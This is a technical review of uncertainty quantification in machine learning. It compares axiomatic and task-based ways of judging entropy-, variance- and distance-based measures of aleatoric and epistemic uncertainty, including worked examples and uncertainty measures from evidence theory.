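# Judging uncertainty estimators by axioms or by task performance

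## What an uncertainty estimator produces and why it is hard to check

An uncertainty estimator is a procedure that gives each prediction of a machine-learning model a number expressing how uncertain that prediction is. If the model diagnoses disease from scans, for example, a doctor might take a second look at the scans with high numbers. An ordinary classifier's class probabilities are a poor substitute because they are often high when the answer is wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) shows two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83 per cent probability and the other as a stone wall with 88 per cent.

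Researchers have proposed many uncertainty estimators but disagree on how to judge them. Some judge an estimator by whether it satisfies certain formal properties, which they call axioms, and others by its task performance. The disagreement persists largely because nobody can look up the true uncertainty of a prediction and compare the estimate with it.

### The parts of an estimator

An estimator has three parts: a trained predictor, a representation of the predictor's uncertainty, and an uncertainty measure that turns the representation into a number.

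In a classification problem with K classes, the predictor takes an input and outputs a vector of probabilities θ = (θ₁, …, θ_K) that sum to one. This vector is a first-order distribution, meaning a distribution over outcomes, and it does not show how well founded the probabilities are. In an example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman borrow, a weather forecaster can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or can put the chance at 20 per cent based on hardly any data.

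A second-order distribution, written Q, is a probability distribution over first-order distributions. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) treats Q as the learner's state of knowledge about one input. The more tightly Q concentrates, the more certain the learner is about the true probabilities. In Bayesian statistics, Q comes from the posterior, the distribution over model parameters given the data, since every setting of the parameters gives its own θ. Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for large neural networks, so practitioners approximate them. With a deep ensemble, they train the same network several times from different random starting weights and treat the resulting predictions as samples from Q. Each member requires a full training run, so ensembles rarely have more than five to ten members. Wimmer and colleagues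 warn that so small a sample will miss parts of Q, which particularly affects estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

The uncertainty measure is a formula whose only input is Q. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) both separate the measure from the representation. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that any method that produces an ensemble can be combined with any measure that works on samples. Choosing the formula is therefore a separate decision from choosing the representation.

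### Aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with an unfamiliar word. Heads and tails are equally likely in a fair toss, and studying the coin will not change that. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty about the outcome from both sources together.

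The distinction matters when one can do something besides predict, such as collect more labels. That is a sensible response to epistemic uncertainty but a waste of money if the uncertainty is pure noise. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the vocabulary to risk analysis and reliability engineering, from which it entered machine learning in the 2010s.

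The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the coin example suggests. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of points that overlap when the data record only one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. A learner limited to the first feature cannot reduce the uncertainty in the overlap, but one that can also measure the second feature can. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, because changing the model class or the set of features can move the same variability from one kind to the other.

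The usual way to put numbers on the three quantities starts from Shannon entropy. For a first-order distribution θ, the entropy in bits is

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k \log_2 \theta_k .$$

It is 0 when one class is certain and, with two classes, reaches its maximum of 1 when both have probability one half. Write θ̄ for the average of θ over Q, which is the prediction the ensemble makes as a whole. Then

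$$\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\,[H(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(Y;\Theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

Here Y is the outcome and Θ is the unknown first-order distribution, treated as a random draw from Q. The aleatoric term is based on the idea that fixing one θ removes all doubt about the probabilities and leaves only randomness. Since the right θ is unknown, the formula averages the remaining entropy over all the candidates. The last term is the mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the individual predictions and their mean, so it grows as the predictions spread apart.

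Suppose an ensemble has two members and the problem has two classes. One member gives the positive class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, so total uncertainty is 1.00 bit. Each member has an entropy of 0.47 bits, which is the aleatoric part, and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both members instead give 0.5, total uncertainty is still 1.00 bit, but each member's entropy is also 1.00 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the first case the members are confident but disagree, while in the second they agree that the two classes are equally likely. A different measure would give different numbers for the same members. The variance of the positive-class probability, for instance, is 0.16 in the first case and 0 in the second.

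### The missing ground truth

Testing a predictor is simple because the test data contain the correct labels, but they don't contain the correct uncertainties. A dataset normally has one label per input, drawn from the true conditional distribution θ*, which gives the probability of each outcome for that input. If the label is "rain", the true chance of rain could have been 0.3 or 0.95. Because θ* is unknown, the true aleatoric uncertainty at that input, H(θ*), is unknown too.

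A model is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which it gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. One label per day is enough to estimate this, given enough days and some way of grouping them. But calibration is a property of groups, so a model that outputs the yearly frequency of rain every morning is calibrated even though it does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. Calibration of the averaged prediction also does not test the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The two ensembles above both predict 0.5, so comparing that prediction with labels cannot distinguish them, although their epistemic uncertainties are 0.53 and 0.

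Epistemic uncertainty is also hard to check because it is unclear what the true value would be. One candidate is the regret, the expected loss of a prediction beyond that of the best possible prediction for the same input. Paplhám and colleagues favour it, with good reason. For a Bayesian model scored by the logarithmic loss, mutual information is exactly the regret expected under the model's own posterior, and it makes sense to compare an expected quantity with the realised one. However, computing the realised regret requires θ*, so single-label data are not enough.

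Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, object to regret as a definition. In a region with almost no training data a predictor may happen to be right. Its regret there is zero, yet the learner had no means of knowing that the guess was good, and one would want the epistemic uncertainty to be high. Their alternative averages the excess loss over all the functions that remain plausible given the training sample. Under squared loss this comes to

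$$\text{epistemic} = \text{variance of the plausible true values} + (\text{their mean} - \text{the model's prediction})^2 .$$

The squared term catches a predictor that is confidently wrong, which the spread of an ensemble can miss altogether.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, make the more basic complaint that researchers use "epistemic" for quantities based on density, information and variance as if they were the same. They treat the terms of the entropy decomposition as estimators. The average entropy of the members estimates the entropy that would remain after unlimited further data, and mutual information estimates how far the entropy would fall. To test these estimates, they used models simple enough for exact Bayesian inference, with 1 to 1,000 training observations. The errors could be large when there were few observations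 and shrank as the data grew. Even exact Bayesian inference therefore does not guarantee accurate estimates, and the estimates are least reliable when data are scarce, which is when epistemic uncertainty matters most.

Two methods partly make up for the missing ground truth. One is to collect many labels for the same input. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and Paplhám and colleagues use the proportion of labels in each class as a stand-in for θ*. With fifty labels, an estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is usable but imprecise. Few datasets have that many labels per input. It is also debatable whether disagreement among people is the right quantity to measure, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) raises the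 questions of how many subjects are needed and how to choose them.

The other way to check an estimator is to use data whose true uncertainty is known. Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated artificial outcomes for them from known families of random functions with known noise, so that they could compute the plausible functions and the true uncertainties directly. They then tested 17 estimation methods. Most gave estimates that followed the variance term of the formula above more closely than the total, and so missed the predictors' bias. This is about as direct a check as anyone has managed, but the outcomes are artificial, and it is unclear how far the result carries over to real ones.

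### Two standards

With ordinary data, researchers have to defend an estimator without comparing it to the truth. The axiomatic standard judges it by axioms, which are formal properties that every acceptable uncertainty measure must have, whatever anyone uses it for. For example, epistemic uncertainty should be zero when Q puts all its weight on a single θ. Researchers check by proof whether a measure satisfies an axiom. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) proposes a measure that adds up one contribution per class, each equal to the variance of the class's probability divided by twice its mean. It proves, without a trained model or dataset, that the sum satisfies three of the properties in Wimmer and colleagues' list and violates two.

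The behavioural standard judges an estimator by how well a task goes when somebody uses its estimates. The task may be selective prediction, where the model can abstain on uncertain inputs, or outlier detection, where the aim is to flag inputs unlike the training data. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the usual reason for relying on these two tasks, which is that ground-truth epistemic uncertainty is unavailable. The two standards do not strictly divide researchers into rival camps. Hüllermeier and Waegeman closed their survey by wishing for an axiomatic basis like the one for entropy, and on the same page described evaluation through better decisions as the normal practice.

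Axioms apply only to the measure, while a task tests the whole estimator, which Hofman and colleagues call the "entire uncertainty pipeline". Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on images of rectangles and then showed them random polygons. They applied the same entropy formulas to a deep ensemble and to a Laplace approximation, which draws its samples from a bell curve around the weights of one trained network. Total uncertainty was roughly five times higher with the Laplace approximation. Nearly all of the Laplace approximation's increase in uncertainty on the polygons was epistemic, while the ensemble's increase was partly aleatoric. A good or bad score on a task could therefore come from the network, the approximation of Q or the formula, and an experiment can isolate the formula only by holding the other two fixed.

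A proof about the formula has the opposite limitation, since it does not protect against a bad Q. Wizgall and colleagues describe a model with too little capacity to fit its data, whose predictions are inaccurate but whose posterior is narrow. A measure that satisfies the axioms must assign this model low epistemic uncertainty.

Task scores can also mislead. Wizgall and colleagues warn that the task may become the definition of epistemic uncertainty when there is no true value to compare estimates with, even though a perfect estimate need not do well on the task. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024), a thesis, reports two misleadingly good results. One language model's uncertainty correlated strongly with its errors because its training had not converged properly. The confidence that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, expressed in words looked well calibrated on a set of trivia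 questions because the questions were easy and the model gave the same high confidence throughout.

"Behaviour" also has a looser sense in this literature, which is how a measure responds when its input changes. Wimmer and colleagues report experiments of this kind under the headings of expected and observed behaviour. As they enlarged the training set from 1 to 100 per cent of the available images, they expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they made the data noisier by lowering the resolution of the images, at one setting to three pixels by three, performance fell steeply while the epistemic estimate mostly stayed flat and very low, except for the Laplace approximation on handwritten digits. These results are informative about trained models, but nobody uses the estimates to abstain, flag or decide anything.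 The experimenters compare the curves with expectations they wrote down beforehand, so such experiments are closer to checking an informal axiom than to testing performance.

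## The axioms proposed for uncertainty measures, and which measures obey them

Axioms for uncertainty measures existed before machine learning researchers used them. Shannon entropy has an axiomatic justification, and researchers working on generalisations of probability drew up similar lists of axioms from the 1990s onwards. Wimmer and colleagues wrote one for measures of a second-order distribution Q because they doubted that the entropy decomposition behaves as a measure of uncertainty should. Sale, Hofman and colleagues later restated the list more precisely in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024).

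### The axioms for classification

TU(Q), AU(Q) and EU(Q) denote the total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty that a measure assigns to Q. As before, Θ is a random draw from Q. δ_θ is the Q that puts all its weight on a single θ. The restated list follows.

- A0 (non-negativity): TU(Q), AU(Q) and EU(Q) ≥ 0. Zero stands for complete certainty, so a negative value would have no meaning.
- A1 (no epistemic uncertainty): EU(Q) = 0 if and only if Q = δ_θ for some θ. A learner that is sure of the probabilities has no epistemic uncertainty, even if the probabilities are those of a fair coin. Wimmer and colleagues required only the "if" half. The "only if" half excludes measures that give zero while the ensemble members still disagree.
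- A2 (ignorance): EU(Q) ≤ EU(U) and TU(Q) ≤ TU(U) for every Q, where U is the uniform distribution over all first-order distributions. U is a common way to represent complete ignorance, on the principle that someone with no reason to favour any possibility should weight them all equally.
- A3 (spread): if Θ′ = Θ + Z, where Z is random noise with E[Z | Θ] = 0, then EU(Q′) ≥ EU(Q) and TU(Q′) ≥ TU(Q). The strict version replaces ≥ with >. Replacing a member at 0.4 with two half-weight members at 0.3 and 0.5 is such a "mean-preserving spread". The average prediction stays the same but the opinions are more scattered.
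- A4 (centre shift): if Θ′ = Θ + z for a constant z that moves the average of Q straight towards equal class probabilities, then AU(Q′) ≥ AU(Q) and TU(Q′) ≥ TU(Q), again with a strict version. The learner knows as much about θ as before, but now believes that the outcome is closer to a fair coin toss.
- A5 (location shift): if Θ′ = Θ + z for any constant z that keeps all the probabilities valid, then EU(Q′) = EU(Q). *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), a paper on variance-based measures, defends this axiom on the ground that epistemic uncertainty should reflect only how much the learner knows, and not how random it believes the outcome to be.

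Sale, Hofman and colleagues add two properties. A6 requires that AU(Q) = 0 whenever every member of Q gives some class a probability of 1, even if that class differs between members. A7, subadditivity, applies when the classes are split into two groups, A and B. If Q_A and Q_B are the parts of Q that concern each group, then TU(Q) ≤ TU(Q_A) + TU(Q_B), and the same must hold for AU and EU. Both properties come from an earlier paper, *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Bengs and colleagues, 2023), which lists nine criteria under different numbering and also requires that neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part exceed the total.

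### Where the entropy-based measures fail

Take a binary outcome and let θ be the probability of the positive class. If Q is uniform on [0, 1], the average prediction is 0.5 and total uncertainty is 1 bit. The aleatoric part is the average entropy over the interval,

$$\int_0^1 H(\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.72 \text{ bits},$$

which leaves a mutual information of 0.28 bits. Now put half the mass of Q at θ = 0 and half at θ = 1. The average prediction is still 0.5 and total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but each member has zero entropy, so mutual information is 1 bit. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore more than three times as high as at the uniform Q, which violates A2.

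Wimmer and colleagues find this odd because the learner with the uniform Q supposedly knows nothing, while the other knows that the outcome is deterministic and needs only one observation to learn what it is. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance. Sale, Bengs and colleagues take the opposite view, although the two papers share authors. Among states with no aleatoric uncertainty, their criterion assigns the greatest epistemic uncertainty to the equal mixture of certain predictions, which for two classes is the half-and-half Q.

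The half-and-half Q also shows that A2 and the strict version of A3 conflict. It is a mean-preserving spread of the uniform Q, produced by moving each θ to 1 with probability θ and to 0 otherwise. Strict A3 therefore requires it to have higher epistemic uncertainty than the uniform Q, but A2 requires that no Q have higher epistemic uncertainty than the uniform one, so no measure can satisfy both. The same holds for total uncertainty, where a measure that satisfies A2 can satisfy at most the weak version of A3.

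A2 is also hard to reconcile with the additive formula TU = AU + EU. If a learner starts out fully ignorant, and TU and EU are both at their maximum on a common scale, then aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, however random the outcome is. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the difference between TU and EU is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

For A5, compare two ensembles with two members each:

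| Members' probabilities | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The second ensemble is the first shifted by 0.4, so its members are just as far apart, but its mutual information is almost four times as high. An approximation from *Not Just How Much, But Where* helps to explain why. For two classes, its per-class sum is Var(Θ) / (2μ(1 − μ)) in natural units, where μ is the average prediction. The denominator shrinks as μ approaches 0 or 1, so the same variance gives a larger sum. The sum satisfies A0, A1 and A3 but, like mutual information, fails A2 and A5.

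Wimmer and colleagues illustrate the A5 violation with uniform distributions on [0.3, 0.7] and [0.45, 0.85], for which they print values of 0.04 and 0.08. Direct integration gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the example does violate A5, but by much less than with the printed values.

Wimmer and colleagues also state, mistakenly, that mutual information violates A3. Their example moves from two members at 0.45 and 0.95 to the uniform Q, but the averages are 0.7 and 0.5, so this is not a mean-preserving spread. Mutual information also rises in the example, from 0.24 to 0.28. Sale, Hofman and colleagues, including Wimmer, later proved that mutual information satisfies strict A3. The divergence of θ from a fixed average is strictly convex in θ, so by Jensen's inequality, adding zero-mean noise to θ raises the expected divergence.

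### Variance-based and distance-based measures

Sale, Hofman and colleagues treat a K-class problem as K yes-or-no questions, measure the uncertainty of each and add up the results. This lets them use variance, which has no obvious meaning for unordered categories:

$$\underbrace{\sum_k \bar\theta_k(1-\bar\theta_k)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\Theta_k(1-\Theta_k)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \mathrm{Var}(\Theta_k)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

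They build a label-wise entropy measure in the same way, and both versions follow from a choice of loss function. With two classes, label-wise entropy is exactly twice ordinary entropy, so the violations above also apply to it.

Sale, Bengs and colleagues instead measure how far Q is from a state that lacks the uncertainty in question. Total uncertainty is the distance to the nearest fully certain prediction, aleatoric uncertainty is the distance to the nearest mixture of certain predictions, and epistemic uncertainty is the distance to the nearest δ_θ. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting how much probability has to move and how far. The measures reduce to

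$$\mathrm{TU} = 1-\max_k \bar\theta_k, \qquad \mathrm{AU} = 1-\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \Theta_k\big], \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \tfrac12 \min_q \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Theta - q\rVert_1 ,$$

where q ranges over all first-order distributions. With two classes, EU is the members' average distance from their median. It is 0.1 for both ensembles in the A5 example, as the axiom requires. For the members at 0.8 and 1.0, TU and AU are also 0.1, so the parts of this measure need not add up to the total.

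The next table collects the theorems of the two papers. Sale, Bengs and colleagues don't consider A4 or the total-uncertainty half of A3, so the table's entries on these for the distance-based measures follow from the measures' formulas.

| Axiom | Entropy-based (label-wise) | Variance-based (label-wise) | Distance-based (Wasserstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 non-negativity | yes | yes | yes |
| A1 EU zero only at a single θ | yes | yes | yes |
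| A2 uniform Q maximal, TU | yes | yes | yes |
| A2 uniform Q maximal, EU | no | no | no |
| A3 spread, EU | strict | strict | weak only |
| A3 spread, TU | weak only | weak only | weak only |
| A4 centre shift, TU | strict | strict | strict |
| A4 centre shift, AU | no | strict | no |
| A5 location shift | no | yes | yes |
| A6 no AU for certain members | yes | yes | yes |
| A7 subadditivity | yes | yes | proved for TU |

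All three families satisfy A3 for total uncertainty only in its weak form, because each computes total uncertainty from the average prediction alone, which a mean-preserving spread does not change. The label-wise paper states the strict form in its theorems, but its appendix proves it only for epistemic uncertainty.

Sale, Bengs and colleagues likewise prove only the weak version for their epistemic measure, and an example shows that the strict version fails. If four members are at 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and the first two move to 0.3 and 0.5, the spread increases but the average distance from the median stays at 0.1.

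The failures on A4 occur only when Q is lopsided. For example, five members at 0.02, 0.49, 0.49, 0.80 and 0.80 average 0.52. Lowering each by 0.02 brings the average to exactly 0.5, so under A4 aleatoric uncertainty should not fall. But the average entropy falls from 0.717 to 0.703 bits, and the distance-based value falls from 0.280 to 0.276. The variance-based value rises slightly.

On this count the variance-based measures do best. They violate only A2 for epistemic uncertainty, which no measure satisfying strict A3 can avoid. But this result depends on weighting all classes equally. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* also considers sums that give some classes more weight. With three classes, doubling the weight of one moves the point of greatest aleatoric uncertainty from equal thirds to probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A4 then fails because equal probabilities are no longer the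 natural centre, which the paper regards as a feature of the weighting.

### The experiments of Wimmer and colleagues

Wimmer and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, the MNIST handwritten digits, synthetic images of rectangles, and a small tabular dataset with two features and four classes. Each ensemble consisted of ten members or ten samples from a Laplace approximation, and the uncertainties were on a scale from 0 to 1.

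The appendix reports large anomalies when training data were scarce. With 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, the deep ensemble's average aleatoric uncertainty was 0.71 and its epistemic uncertainty was 0.23. With all the images, its aleatoric uncertainty was only 0.05, so most of the uncertainty that the formula had labelled irreducible disappeared with more data. With 1 per cent of the handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty was 0.017 for the deep ensemble and 0.77 for the Laplace approximation.

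In another test they trained models to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them shapes increasingly close to a square. They expected aleatoric uncertainty to rise as the right class became ambiguous. It roughly did for the deep ensemble, but with the Laplace approximation most of the increase was in epistemic uncertainty. They also randomly reassigned the labels of up to 75 per cent of the points in the table. Aleatoric uncertainty rose, as it should, while epistemic uncertainty stayed very low for an ensemble of small neural networks and rose slightly for a random forest. Giving the forest deeper trees considerably reduced its aleatoric estimate, though its performance changed little.

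Ensemble size does not seem to explain these results. Ensembles of 2 to 50 members gave fairly stable estimates on the tabular data, and ensembles of five and ten members gave similar results on the images.

The failure of A2 helps us interpret the low epistemic values. With ten classes, a uniform Q has a mutual information of only 0.16 on the normalised scale, so the CIFAR-10 ensemble's 0.23 is above the value for complete ignorance. But the experiments are weak evidence for the axioms, because they include no measure that satisfies the axioms the entropy-based measures violate. They therefore cannot show that such a measure would have behaved better. The 45-fold gap on the handwritten digits comes from how the two methods approximate Q.

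### Axioms for regression

In regression, the target is a number and the model's first-order prediction is a density, such as a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². In the Gaussian case, Q is a distribution over the pair (μ, σ²). Bülte, Sale and colleagues (2025) adapted the list of axioms to this setting in *An Axiomatic Assessment of Entropy- and Variance-based Uncertainty Quantification in Regression*, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026.

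A0 and A1 carry over unchanged. The others need more work because the outcomes are unbounded and no uniform distribution covers them all. Under the new A2, epistemic uncertainty is greatest when Q has infinite variance in every parameter and least when Q has zero variance. The new A3 requires that, when θ is known, aleatoric uncertainty not fall as the variance of the outcome rises. The spread axiom becomes A4 and covers a spread in any one parameter, so it applies equally to greater disagreement about σ² and about μ. A5 is still the location-shift axiom.

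Entropy violates A0 here. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and for a Gaussian it is

$$h = \tfrac12 \ln(2\pi e\,\sigma^2),$$

which falls below zero when σ is less than about 0.24. A forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres has an aleatoric uncertainty of −0.88 nats (units of the natural logarithm). In centimetres the same forecast has +3.72. Adding a constant cannot repair this, since the entropy has no lower bound. Entropy also violates A5 and the upper limit in A2. Bülte and colleagues give an example in which a Q with infinite variance has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.37 and one with finite variance has 0.52.

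The variance-based measure satisfies A0 but violates A1. It splits the variance of the outcome into the average of the members' variances (aleatoric) and the variance of their means (epistemic). If one member predicts a mean of 0 with variance 1 and another a mean of 0 with variance 9, the epistemic part is zero, although they disagree widely about the noise. The entropy-based measure gives 0.26 nats for the same pair. This problem doesn't arise in classification, where the class probabilities are the whole prediction. Because its epistemic part depends only on the means, the variance-based measure also violates strict A4. It satisfies A5 for the Gaussian and other families whose mean is a linear function of one parameter.

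Bülte and colleagues prefer variance overall but concede that the choice of axioms is ambiguous, and they leave open whether any measure could satisfy all of them. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes an alternative to both entropy and variance, building single-number measures from the smallest regions that contain a given share of the probability.

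### Axioms for credal sets

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. It records which distributions are plausible without saying how plausible each one is. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, collect five axioms for a measure f that assigns a number to a credal set C:

- Boundedness: f(C) lies between 0 and some fixed maximum.
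- Continuity: a small change to the set produces only a small change in f(C).
- Monotonicity: if C ⊆ D, then f(C) ≤ f(D). Admitting more distributions as plausible cannot reduce uncertainty.
- Probability consistency: if C contains a single distribution, f(C) depends on that distribution alone.
- Extreme points: one can compute f(C) from the corners of the set. For a set built from an ensemble, this means that one need only look at the members.

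The last of these is mainly a computational requirement. It matters because some older measures are slow to compute, such as the generalised Hartley measure, which sums over every subset of the classes.

Monotonicity takes the place of A2, since the set of all distributions contains every other credal set and so must have the greatest uncertainty. The dispute over A2 doesn't arise when there are two classes, because the uniform Q and the half-and-half Q correspond to the same credal set, the whole interval from 0 to 1.

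González-García and colleagues define total uncertainty as the distance from the nearest certain prediction to the farthest member of the set, and epistemic uncertainty as half the greatest distance between two members. Both satisfy all five axioms. The epistemic measure also stays the same when the set moves without changing shape, which is the counterpart of A5. For two classes, if the probability of one class ranges from a to b, epistemic uncertainty is (b − a)/2, so the intervals [0.4, 0.6] and [0.8, 1.0] both have an epistemic uncertainty of 0.1.

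Aleatoric uncertainty is harder to fit into the scheme because the distributions in a set can differ in how random they are. The proposed measure is the whole range of values, from lowest to highest. The highest value satisfies the first four axioms, but the lowest violates monotonicity because it can fall when the set grows to include a less random distribution.

### The case for axioms

The best argument for axioms is that a proof covers every possible Q, while a benchmark tests a measure only on the Qs that particular models produce for particular inputs. For example, a ten-member ensemble can never produce the uniform Q, and a regression benchmark may contain few inputs for which the members predict the same mean but different noise levels. A user of the variance-based measure could meet such an input after deployment and get an epistemic uncertainty of zero. The axiomatic analysis identifies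 this failure in advance and explains it.

A measure can also be checked against axioms without ground truth. Mutual information is different for the members at 0.8 and 1.0 than for the members at 0.4 and 0.6, and we can see this without knowing the true epistemic uncertainty of either pair. González-García and colleagues make the related point that, since any empirical evaluation of uncertainty is indirect, it helps to know how a measure will behave before testing it on a task. A single counterexample can refute a general claim about a measure, and checking one takes a few lines of arithmetic and no training runs.

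The argument is only as good as the axioms, however, and González-García and colleagues leave open whether one list can serve every task.

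## Whether obeying axioms makes a measure fit for use

Some researchers recommend a measure for practical work because of the axioms it satisfies. Moral-García and Abellán (2021), in *Required mathematical properties and behaviors of uncertainty measures on belief intervals*, compared measures for belief intervals, which give each outcome a lower and an upper probability. They call one of them, the maximum entropy, the most suitable for applications because it alone meets every requirement on their list. This recommendation depends on four premises:

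1. There is one concept of uncertainty, and people can know its properties before deciding what to use a measure for.
2. The listed axioms state those properties.
3. A measure that breaks one of the axioms is defective, whatever its use.
4. A measure that obeys all of them is fit for use.

Other arguments from axioms need only some of these. Someone who rejects mutual information because it violates A5, for instance, relies on the first three.

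### The example of evidence theory

Shannon entropy is the model for the axiomatic approach. Shannon wanted a function of a probability distribution that is continuous, grows with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely, and does not depend on whether one makes a choice at once or in stages. For example, one can draw directly from three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, or toss a fair coin and, if it lands tails, make a second draw with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy is 1.46 bits either way, since 1 + ½ × 0.92 = 1.46. Apart from the choice of unit, entropy is the only function with all three properties.

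Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, generalises probability by letting people assign belief to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes. A mass function divides a total of 1 among the sets. Suppose a doctor's evidence gives mass 0.5 to flu, 0.3 to "flu or a cold", and 0.2 to "flu, a cold or an allergy". The belief in flu is 0.5, the mass that supports it directly, while its plausibility is 1 because none of the evidence excludes it. For a cold, belief is 0 and plausibility is 0.5.

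Uncertainty in this theory has two sources. Non-specificity comes from putting mass on large sets, and is greatest when all the mass is on the set of all outcomes, which represents total ignorance. Conflict comes from dividing the mass among different sets, for example by giving each individual outcome an equal share.

Here the axioms have not led to a single measure. Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026), in *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory*, count 65 measures, 43 of them from the last decade. They list five of the most widely accepted properties:

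- Probabilistic consistency: if all the mass is on single outcomes, the measure equals Shannon entropy.
- Set consistency: if all the mass is on one set A, the measure equals log₂|A|, where |A| is the number of outcomes in A. This is Hartley's measure, from 1928.
- Subadditivity: the uncertainty about two quantities together is no more than the sum of the uncertainties about each.
- Additivity: if the two quantities do not interact, it equals that sum.
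- Monotonicity: if one mass function gives every set at least as much belief as another does, its uncertainty is no higher.

Many researchers use measures that lack some of these properties. The most influential measure is Deng entropy, from 2016:

$$U_D(m) = -\sum_{A} m(A)\,\log_2 \frac{m(A)}{2^{|A|}-1} .$$

For total ignorance about two outcomes, Deng entropy is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, but set consistency requires 1 bit. If the evidence then improves, so that each outcome has a mass of 1/5 and the pair keeps 3/5, Deng entropy rises to log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. This violates monotonicity, because belief in each outcome has increased and belief in the pair has not fallen. Researchers nevertheless use the measure in fault diagnosis and for combining sensor readings, where less uncertain sources get more weight. In Pellegrini and Brunelli's diagram of which measures derive from which, 15 of the 82 links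 start from Deng entropy, and the measure with the next most has 7.

The number of measures is not in itself a good argument against axioms, because the axioms may be sound and people may have ignored them. Pellegrini and Brunelli think the field has neglected formal properties, and in their review they call for more scrutiny. Many papers introduced a measure without checking any formal properties, or "validated" it on a few numerical examples.

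But researchers also disagree about the properties. The review cites two who in 2021 rejected the first four on the list, and others who question monotonicity because it does not fit Dempster's rule, the theory's standard method for combining evidence. Pellegrini and Brunelli suggest that this is because a belief function can be interpreted as a generalised probability or as a weight of evidence, and the two interpretations call for different operations. The right properties may then depend on the interpretation, which people who propose measures hardly ever state. This counts against there being a single concept of uncertainty, even within one formalism.

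### Properties and behaviour

In 2008 Abellán and Masegosa distinguished two kinds of requirement on measures of total uncertainty in evidence theory. Requirements on properties are mathematical conditions like the five above. Requirements on behaviour are meant to keep any new measure from repeating the shortcomings that researchers had found in existing ones. Pellegrini and Brunelli describe four behavioural requirements from the later literature. A measure should be computable by an efficient algorithm, be separable into conflict and non-specificity, respond to changes in the mass function, and extend to more general theories.

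The distinction is useful because a measure can have all the right mathematical properties and still be hard to use. The distinction also weakens the claim that people can know the requirements in advance, because researchers learned the behavioural requirements from the failures of earlier measures, and the need for an efficient algorithm has nothing to do with the concept of uncertainty.

The demand for separability has led many researchers to define total uncertainty as a sum. A measure from 1993, for example, is

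$$U(m) = \underbrace{\sum_A m(A)\log_2\frac{1}{m(A)}}_{\text{conflict}} + \underbrace{\sum_A m(A)\log_2|A|}_{\text{non-specificity}} .$$

Pellegrini and Brunelli doubt this rule. A sum lets any decrease in conflict offset an equal increase in non-specificity, and it weights the two terms equally although their ranges differ. With ten outcomes, non-specificity cannot exceed 3.3 bits, but conflict can reach almost 10 bits if the mass is spread evenly over all 1,023 non-empty sets. Decision theorists have worked out the conditions for adding separate criteria, but according to the review, nobody has discussed whether uncertainty measures meet them.

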